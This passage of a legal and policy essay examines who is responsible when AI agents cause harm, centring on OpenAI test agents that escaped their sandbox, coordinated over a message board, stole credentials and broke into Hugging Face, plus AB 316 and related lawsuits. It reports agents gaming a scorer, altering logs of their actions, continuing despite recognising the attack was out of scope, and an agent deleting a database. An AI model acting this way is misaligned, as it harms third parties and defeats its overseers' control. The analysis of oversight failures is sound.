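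Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here is a term from agency law and refers to the company, not its software. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over to Workday the job of deciding whom to reject, which their own staff used to do. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

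These rulings decided what Mobley could try to prove, not whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. They still cause problems for a supplier that calls its product just a tool, because Lin's distinction depends on how much of the decision the customer has handed over. The more a vendor advertises that its system makes decisions for customers, the harder it will be for the vendor to compare itself to a spreadsheet maker. The theory would help plaintiffs less against the developer of a general-purpose model, which may not know that anyone is using it to hire people.

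Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, so that losses from bad luck fall on a company able to reduce them rather than on the victim. In the PocketOS case, that company might well have been Railway. In the hospital case, the wholesaler and the developer would each argue that the other was better placed to prevent the harm, and the problem of many hands would return.

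Courts in some places already have a partial answer in joint and several liability. A victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible, which must then recover the others' shares. If the wholesaler and the developer were both liable for the hospital's losses, the hospital could collect everything from the one that was easier to sue. This is hard on a company that contributed little but has to cover the shares of insolvent partners. But otherwise the hospital would bear those shares, and it did not choose any of these partners.

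A company may pay under either rule and still not explain what happened. PocketOS got its data back within days, but its customers would also want assurance that the next agent with a stray token will have to wait for someone's approval.

In both cases, people failed to keep control. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it, and the developers' tests reached organisations they were never meant to touch. Railway and Anthropic accepted part of the responsibility, while Crane largely blamed his suppliers and Meta blamed its contractor.

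## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

When one of Meta's tests went wrong, Meta could blame a contractor. But OpenAI had built the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, chosen the test and run it on its own systems, so it could blame only itself or the agents.

### From the first warnings to the admission

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers, and a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

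OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on 26 August, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. The trouble began two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training the research model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| **12–26 May** | Left each other notes on a shared service for installing software, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May |
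| **26–27 June** | Gained administrator access to the shared service | An alarm led on-call staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that it need not stop |
| **4–7 July** | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff found the administrator access, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| **8–10 July** | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed | OpenAI did not notice |
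| **11–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| **16–17 July** | Were still active inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| **19 July** | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alarm led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| **20–21 July** | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and made this public the next day |

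Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to separate real alarms from false ones, and it reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, so it reported the attack to law enforcement without naming anyone.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. But people at the company had known for nearly two months that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or see why the messages mattered. That may be true, but on-call staff had identified the message board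 eight days earlier.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and took credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

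The agents were mostly trying to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them unless they had used the intended weakness. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face.

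Their belief was mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, without breaking into another company.

OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for answers to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents were trying to understand the scorer. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap, so the difference may not be important.

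It matters more whether the agents could tell that the attack was forbidden, and the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read indicates that at least two could. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune (2026) had written in late July that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking, but this reasoning contradicts the second claim. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about that.

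At least one agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. This evidence comes from text the models generate while working on a task, which may not reveal everything that influences their behavior. It is still better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agents produced it before they acted rather than in response to a demand for an explanation.

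### Two lists

Some parts of this story were nobody's decision, while others were choices that OpenAI made. No person chose or foresaw the following:

- Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited each of them to one weakness in one program.
- Agents with separate tasks organised themselves, divided up the work and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing to help the others.
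- The agents discovered flaws in other companies' software that the makers did not know about.
- They acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them.
- The research model had increasingly learned during training to probe the systems around it. OpenAI measured this only when it went back through its records after the attack.

People at OpenAI did choose these things:

- They trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, using a system of rewards that sometimes paid out for cheating.
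- They ran the tests without the filters, the fuller instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.
- They let agents that were supposed to be isolated share one service, which could itself reach the internet.
- They monitored the written reasoning of agents mainly when staff used them for programming, and much less in research.
- They restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator access, and launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

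Most of these choices had a sensible purpose. Customers want agents that keep trying, and agents need software packages to do useful work. OpenAI turned off its filters because they would have blocked the tasks, and it wanted to know what its models could do before deciding how to restrict them. Testing for dangerous behavior requires letting it happen, but developers shouldn't run such tests where they could harm the public.

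The missing instructions are harder to justify. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. Telling an agent to stay out of other people's computers would not obviously spoil a test of how well it can exploit the intended target. But better instructions would not have been enough. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the first way into Hugging Face.

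The training incentives belong partly on both lists. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI did not set out to reward break-ins, and nobody approved this particular reward. But AI researchers have known for at least a decade that systems find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI cites its own early work on the problem. Its engineers therefore had good reason to expect something like this, although they could not have predicted the exact method.

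Items also move from the first list to the second as people learn. When an agent first left a note for another in May, OpenAI could reasonably say it had not expected this. By 7 July, staff had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take control of the service they shared. OpenAI was still surprised by the attack on Hugging Face, but it should have expected another escape from the test environment. If the leaders who approved the restart didn't know what their colleagues had seen, that explains the mistake but doesn't excuse the company, which was responsible for getting such reports to them.

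### Loss of control and negligence

The same incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. Negligence is a failure by people to take reasonable care, while loss of control is a state of the system. If a zookeeper leaves a gate unlatched and a tiger gets out, the keeper has been negligent and the tiger is out of control.

People clearly lost control of OpenAI's agents for a time. From 8 to 19 July the agents acted outside their test, and nobody directed or corrected them. About half of this period came after Hugging Face had shut them out. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, and nothing suggests that anyone had noticed the attack and ended it.

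OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alarm went off on 19 July, so this was not the irreversible loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The episode had features of both active and passive loss of control. In the active part, the agents worked around barriers, and nearly a hundred altered the record of some of their own actions, mostly in small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. They rarely seemed to be hiding anything from people. The passive part came on 27 June, when people who could have stopped the test looked at what the agents were doing and decided to let them continue.

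The case that OpenAI was negligent is strongest for the ten days after that decision. OpenAI had an alarm, a correct diagnosis and then proof of a serious break-in, yet it resumed the tests two days later with the research model and without finding out what the agents had been saying to each other. The precautions it lacked were also mostly familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are not new, and recommends isolating systems that run code and giving each account only the access it needs. Both measures would also help against human intruders.

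In OpenAI's defence, it responded to the break-in by taking the service offline, removing the shared credential, blocking the routes it knew about and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then found new flaws. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and a court might hesitate to find that a reasonable company would have prepared for something that had no known precedent. Hugging Face also had professional defences, and the agents got through them.

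That defence is convincing for the route the agents took, but less so for the decision to keep going. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but the claim reflects badly on OpenAI, because it had long used the same basic method to monitor agents that did programming work for its staff. No court has found OpenAI negligent, but on the published facts it seems likely that more care would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had enough warning to know it should take more care.

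### The word "rogue"

The agents had taken over a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that "the rogue agent" had used the machine. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes this remark on his blog, where he files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks". "Rogue" suggests that the agent turned against its owner, while "accidental" suggests that the attack happened without anyone intending it.

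Critics of the word "rogue" say it lets companies avoid responsibility. Gebru and her co-authors made the same objection in 2023 to talk of powerful digital minds. The second list supports the critics. If the explanation is that an agent went rogue, there seems to be little reason to ask who rewarded it for probing other systems, who let it share a service with thousands of other agents, or who restarted the test.

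The word is also inaccurate because it suggests one bad agent among many obedient ones. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The word also suggests that the agents departed from what they had learned, but OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour. When nearly every agent in a position to misbehave does so, the fault probably lies in how the company made them and set them to work.

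Other people worry more about the opposite mistake, which is to deny that the agents pursued goals and call the attack a software fault or a badly configured test. They think this hides what made the attack dangerous. The first list supports them. A software fault doesn't look for another way out after it has been fixed, but the agents did something like that in July. OpenAI's staff treated the break-in as an ordinary security problem, closed the routes they had found and restarted the tests. Within two days, agents had reached the internet again by other means. The repair failed partly because the staff fixed flaws in the software without changing the agents' reasons for looking for them.

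Both sides are therefore right about something, and they disagree less than they seem to. The critics want to know who is responsible, while their opponents want people to understand what the system can do. An AI agent can pursue a goal without being a moral agent, so people can describe accurately what it did and still hold the company, not the software, responsible.

OpenAI avoids the word in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it calls the attack a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The second phrase is true, but it covers only the first list. The company also calls the incident a warning for the whole world as well as for itself. That is fair as a forecast of what other agents may do, but a bit generous as an account of this attack, because nobody outside OpenAI had received an alarm on 27 June. It would be plainer to say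 that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which states both what the agents did and whose they were.

### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell

Besides reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing in Sydney followed on 6 October.

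The two cases differ most in how soon the victim heard. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack. Australia did not hear until at least ten days after OpenAI's discovery, and perhaps as many as forty, depending on when in August the discovery came. By then, more than ten weeks had passed since the agents accessed the portal.

Some delay can be justified. A company searching old records may find thousands of suspicious connections, most of them harmless, and a false alarm wastes other people's time. Statistics are also usually less sensitive than patients' files, so OpenAI may have thought the matter less urgent. But it was not really for OpenAI to decide how serious the access was. A system's owner knows what is on it and can check for damage, and the records needed for this may disappear after a few months. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August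 that its agents seemed to have accessed the portal and that it was still investigating.

For comparison, European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data it holds. The rule isn't aimed at companies whose agents get into somebody else's system, and it wouldn't apply if the statistics contained no personal data. But it shows that legislators think a first notice can come before a full investigation.

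The Australian case is in one respect the better test of whether OpenAI accepts responsibility. OpenAI had little chance of hiding its involvement by the time it told Hugging Face, which had already announced the attack, called in the authorities and found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own records. In the Australian case OpenAI discovered the problem itself, so prompt notice depended much more on its willingness to give it. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving notice, but it took longer than it did with Hugging Face, where it was under more pressure.

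### How much responsibility OpenAI accepted

Once a company has lost control of an AI system, it can no longer meet its duty to prevent the harm, but it can still tell the victims promptly, explain what happened, repair the damage and change its practices.

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually detailed. OpenAI published dates and times, the warnings of May and June, the decision to let the test continue and the rewards that had encouraged bad habits. A company that wanted to blame its agents would have left most of this out. But OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought stopping was unnecessary, or who approved the restart and what they knew. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs.

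The outside investigation does not fill these gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and used AI models to help them read the reasoning of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they asked. But they had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to fix its problems. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not public, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They therefore examined most of the first list, but the second still rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

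They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that Sol may have made the agents look better than they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. By METR's standard, OpenAI's cooperation was a good beginning. One advantage of a hearing is that the company doesn't choose the questions.

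Less is public about what OpenAI did to repair the damage. It helped Hugging Face identify stolen credentials, removed files that the agents had stored elsewhere and worked with the maker of the flawed software to test the fixes. But its plan of action is almost entirely about its own systems and doesn't mention paying anyone. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the incident is still likely to raise questions about liability.

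The change of practice is easier to assess, because some of it delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

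OpenAI's conduct changed between June and September, whatever its motive. It faced angry officials and nervous customers, so it may have acted purely out of self-interest. It did begin releasing another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, between two of these pauses. But in June staff found agents misusing a shared service and let the test run, whereas in September they stopped the run and then much else. OpenAI also has a new rule for the most serious alarms. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the people on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test run, which they don't seem to have thought necessary.

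The September escape also shows that the improvements announced in August were not enough. OpenAI's acceptance of responsibility may still have been sincere, since a developer can take its duty seriously without knowing how to fulfil it. But how much a pause helps depends on the conditions for ending it. OpenAI says it will resume when it is confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the company to judge its own readiness, much as it did on 7 July.

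People lost control of OpenAI's agents for eleven days in July. OpenAI accepted much of the responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face but was slower to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

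## California's ban on blaming the AI and the lawsuits that test it

OpenAI has so far largely decided for itself how much responsibility to accept for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but two plaintiffs have now asked a California court to decide. Under a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, but the company has other defences that may matter more.

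### What the ban covers

California's ban is section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, usually called AB 316. Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced the bill, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

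Those three verbs cover everyone in the hospital case. The developer built the agent, the wholesaler and its manager used it, and a firm that adapted it for wholesalers would have modified it. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the ban applies even to a company that knows little about how its supplier's model works. But the ban covers only civil cases, so it doesn't help a prosecutor prove a crime.

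The ban matters because courts may excuse a careless person when someone else's act comes between the carelessness and the damage. For example, if a camper fails to put out his fire properly and a stranger then pours petrol on it and burns down the forest, the camper may escape liability. A company could have argued that its AI agent, like the stranger, chose what to do. AB 316 rules out that argument, so the company has to answer for the agent's choice as it would for any other behaviour of its product.

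Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the hospital sued in California, the wholesaler could argue that a flooded road would have stopped the delivery anyway, or that nobody could have expected the agent to cancel a medical contract. It could also blame the developer for leaving out a confirmation step.

### How a developer can still win

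The California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly's final vote, works through a hypothetical case. In it, a company called XYZ makes navigation software for self-driving cars. It skips several recommended safety checks to save money and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car then reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian.

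The pedestrian has a strong negligence claim. XYZ owed the public reasonable care, it skimped on testing, and the crash would not have happened without the faulty software. Road closures are common, so the danger was foreseeable. Under AB 316, XYZ can't defend itself by arguing that the software decided to accelerate.

Now suppose XYZ has run every recommended test, including thousands of simulated road closures. The car accelerates because new reflective paint on a parked lorry, seen at dusk, makes the software mistake a barrier for open road. Nobody in the industry has seen this problem before, and no existing test would have revealed it. XYZ still can't argue that the software acted autonomously. But its engineers can testify that a careful company would not have expected this failure, and if the jury believes them, the pedestrian loses her negligence claim.

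She might still win a strict liability claim for a defect if the court treated the software as a product. The software was equally autonomous in both versions, but the result under negligence law differs because XYZ took more care in the second.

According to the staff analysis, the bill is meant to block the claim that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A court would normally follow the text of the law. A lawyer who may not blame the AI can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, perhaps using the same witnesses.

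As in the hospital case, the answer depends on how broadly a judge describes the danger. Nobody foresaw the paint, but any maker of self-driving cars could foresee that a camera would sometimes misread a barrier. AB 316 doesn't specify which description to use. It also leaves a version of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the victim bears the loss if the harm was unforeseeable and no strict liability applies.

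### Whether California needed the law

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with the argument that AB 316 forbids. The committee's one example of an attempt was the most famous one, Air Canada's defence of its chatbot. Relying on a news report, the committee's staff attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the phrase was the tribunal's, so Air Canada may not quite have made the argument that California banned.

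Supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. Its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, observes that an AI system has no bank account or liability insurance. A victim who could blame only the system would get nothing. The institute also compared the ban to the rule that a negligent owner can't shift blame to his dog.

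TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill risked making companies strictly liable for any harm associated with AI. The industry group Chamber of Progress said the bill would discourage investment, and complained that legislators were restricting defenses before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs should be able to sue. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records these objections and the committee staff's reply that the bill did not change the grounds for liability.

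TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later raised a more precise objection, that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where it was relevant to foreseeability or to another party's fault. Legislators responded on 2 September 2025 by adding the list of defences that defendants can still use. The Children's Advocacy Institute told Newsom that this had removed the opposition, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents a day after the amendment.

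Given that list, the claim about strict liability is wrong, because a plaintiff still has to prove everything she had to prove before. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, stressed that the bill would not make cases easier to prove. This makes AB 316 hard to object to, but it also suggests that the direct effect will be small. The law might still change how companies behave. Baker Botts advises them to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, because they will need these to show that they took care. Some companies will do little more than produce paperwork, but they will have to run at least some tests in order to record them.

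The Assembly privacy committee's analysis also bears on the 2023 dispute. Its staff wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings", and evidently saw no conflict between this and their warning, in the same document, of both active and passive loss of control. They also described a system that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to score more points by driving in circles and crashing.

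### The suit by LASST

On 29 September 2026, the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LASST alleges that the attack on Hugging Face broke the state's anti-hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

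According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to set the agents tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. It also argues that OpenAI unfairly makes others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, citing as an example a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

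LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The injunction would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. It would repeat what the law already requires, but a company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court. The word "knowingly" is a bigger weakness, because if agents escape again, OpenAI could say that it didn't know about that escape either.

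The group also has to show that it is entitled to sue. It told POLITICO that, as far as it knew, no AI agent had hacked it, but it claims that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it wouldn't, and because Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

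LASST cites AB 316 in its complaint. OpenAI has not publicly used the argument that the law forbids. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had taken a series of actions after a serious incident, but called the suit "completely without merit". No ruling in the case has been reported.

### The suit by California's attorney general

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His main allegation in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

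Bonta therefore attacks the defence that AB 316 leaves open. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that no human directed the agents' actions. Bonta doesn't have to dispute this, because if the company should have expected an escape, it doesn't help that nobody ordered one. Although he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, he accuses OpenAI of repeatedly losing control of its agents and objects to using that loss of control as an excuse.

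According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, and a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more. The dates matter more than the number, because incidents before July would help show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones would help show that a court should intervene now.

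In the complaint, Bonta also challenges OpenAI's reputation for openness about the attack. He alleges that the company refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a detailed report on one famous incident and still be reluctant to hand over its records of others.

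Besides unfair competition, Bonta alleges a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

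The size of those penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. With a million such people, the penalty against a single defendant would be $2.5 billion. The allegations about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than those about the attack itself.

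Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also listed OpenAI's steps since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

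The fact that other laboratories' agents have also escaped from tests is not a complete defense. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every laboratory knows that agents escape, it is also harder for any of them to call the next escape unforeseeable. At last report, no court had ruled on Bonta's claims.

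### When executives' warnings become evidence

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, several months earlier. The state accuses the company of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. In the complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Florida is suing under its consumer protection law over a product that people chose to use, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test.

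On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. This goes much further than California's request. Even if Florida proves everything it alleges about ChatGPT, a judge could order changes to the chatbot without stopping all of OpenAI's research, some of which might make its products safer.

Florida claims that OpenAI knew the dangers, which raises the question of what companies' own statements prove. On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued, using AI executives' warnings about their technology against their companies. The Children's Advocacy Institute had done the same when it lobbied for AB 316. It quoted a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and noted that Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it.

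Such warnings are useful but limited evidence. An executive who says that AI could destroy humanity hasn't predicted that a particular test will leak. Courts care about the kind of harm, and a warning that general covers nearly every kind. More specific warnings are harder to explain away. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

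Senator Josh Hawley accuses AI companies of warning of catastrophe while trying to avoid blame for it. The charge is fair against a company that publicly predicts disaster and then tells a court that nobody could have seen it coming. But if plaintiffs can quote every warning, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, which would leave the public less informed. Courts could reduce that risk by giving more weight to what a company did about a danger than to whether it warned of it. A developer that warned that its AI could escape and built strong barriers should do better in court than one that did neither.

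### The intent problem in hacking law

Neither California suit relies on the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act's central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, which is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Some of the agents wrote that they had no permission and carried on, which looks like intent, but an agent can't be a defendant.

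Courts can often treat an employee's intention as the company's if he was doing his job. No settled rule lets them do the same with software. Gervais and Nay propose allowing this for compensation but not for criminal convictions, which seems a sensible compromise. A company should perhaps pay for what its agents did on purpose, but it would be unjust to send a person to prison for an intention that no person had.

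AB 316 doesn't solve this problem. It bars one defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove every part of her claim, which sometimes includes the defendant's state of mind. The Assembly privacy committee's staff left open how claims such as fraud and defamation would work when an AI system causes the harm.

By referring to willful blindness, LASST is trying to attribute the missing knowledge to a person. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A California court might use a different test, but this one would be difficult to meet. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board. If so, they may have been careless not to ask, but LASST would have to show that somebody suspected the truth and chose not to look.

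Bonta's claims largely avoid the difficulty, because a business practice can be unfair, or a statement misleading, without anyone intending to break into a computer, and careless conduct can create a nuisance.

A federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, another dispute about AI agents and hacking law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. The customers had agreed to this but Amazon had not, so the dispute was largely about whose permission counts. Intent was a smaller obstacle, because Perplexity built the agent to shop this way. OpenAI did not build its agents to enter Hugging Face, and there was never any doubt that Hugging Face objected to the access. Deciding whose permission counts would not settle who intended the access when an agent does something its developer never wanted.

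### Two federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed two ways around the problem. The Hawley–Murphy bill targets reckless operators and missing safeguards. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway without a good reason, so nobody would have to prove that a company wanted its agents to break in. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make a company liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

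The proposals and the existing rules differ mainly in what someone has to prove about the people behind the agents.

| Rule | What matters about the people | The hard question after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal hacking law** | Whether they intended the access | Can an agent's intention count as the company's? |
| **LASST's theory** | Whether they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing | Who at OpenAI suspected another escape? |
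| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Whether they were reckless and what safeguards were missing | What did those who restarted the tests on 7 July know? |
| **Negligence** | Whether they took reasonable care against foreseeable harm | What would a careful developer have done? |
| **Trahan's draft** | Reasonable care is no defence | How much harm did the agents cause? |

The Hawley–Murphy approach separates careless companies from unlucky ones. But recklessness depends on what people knew, so a company whose staff never pass bad news upwards could look less reckless than one with good internal reporting. Looking for missing safeguards helps, because an investigator can check whether a safeguard existed without establishing what anyone knew.

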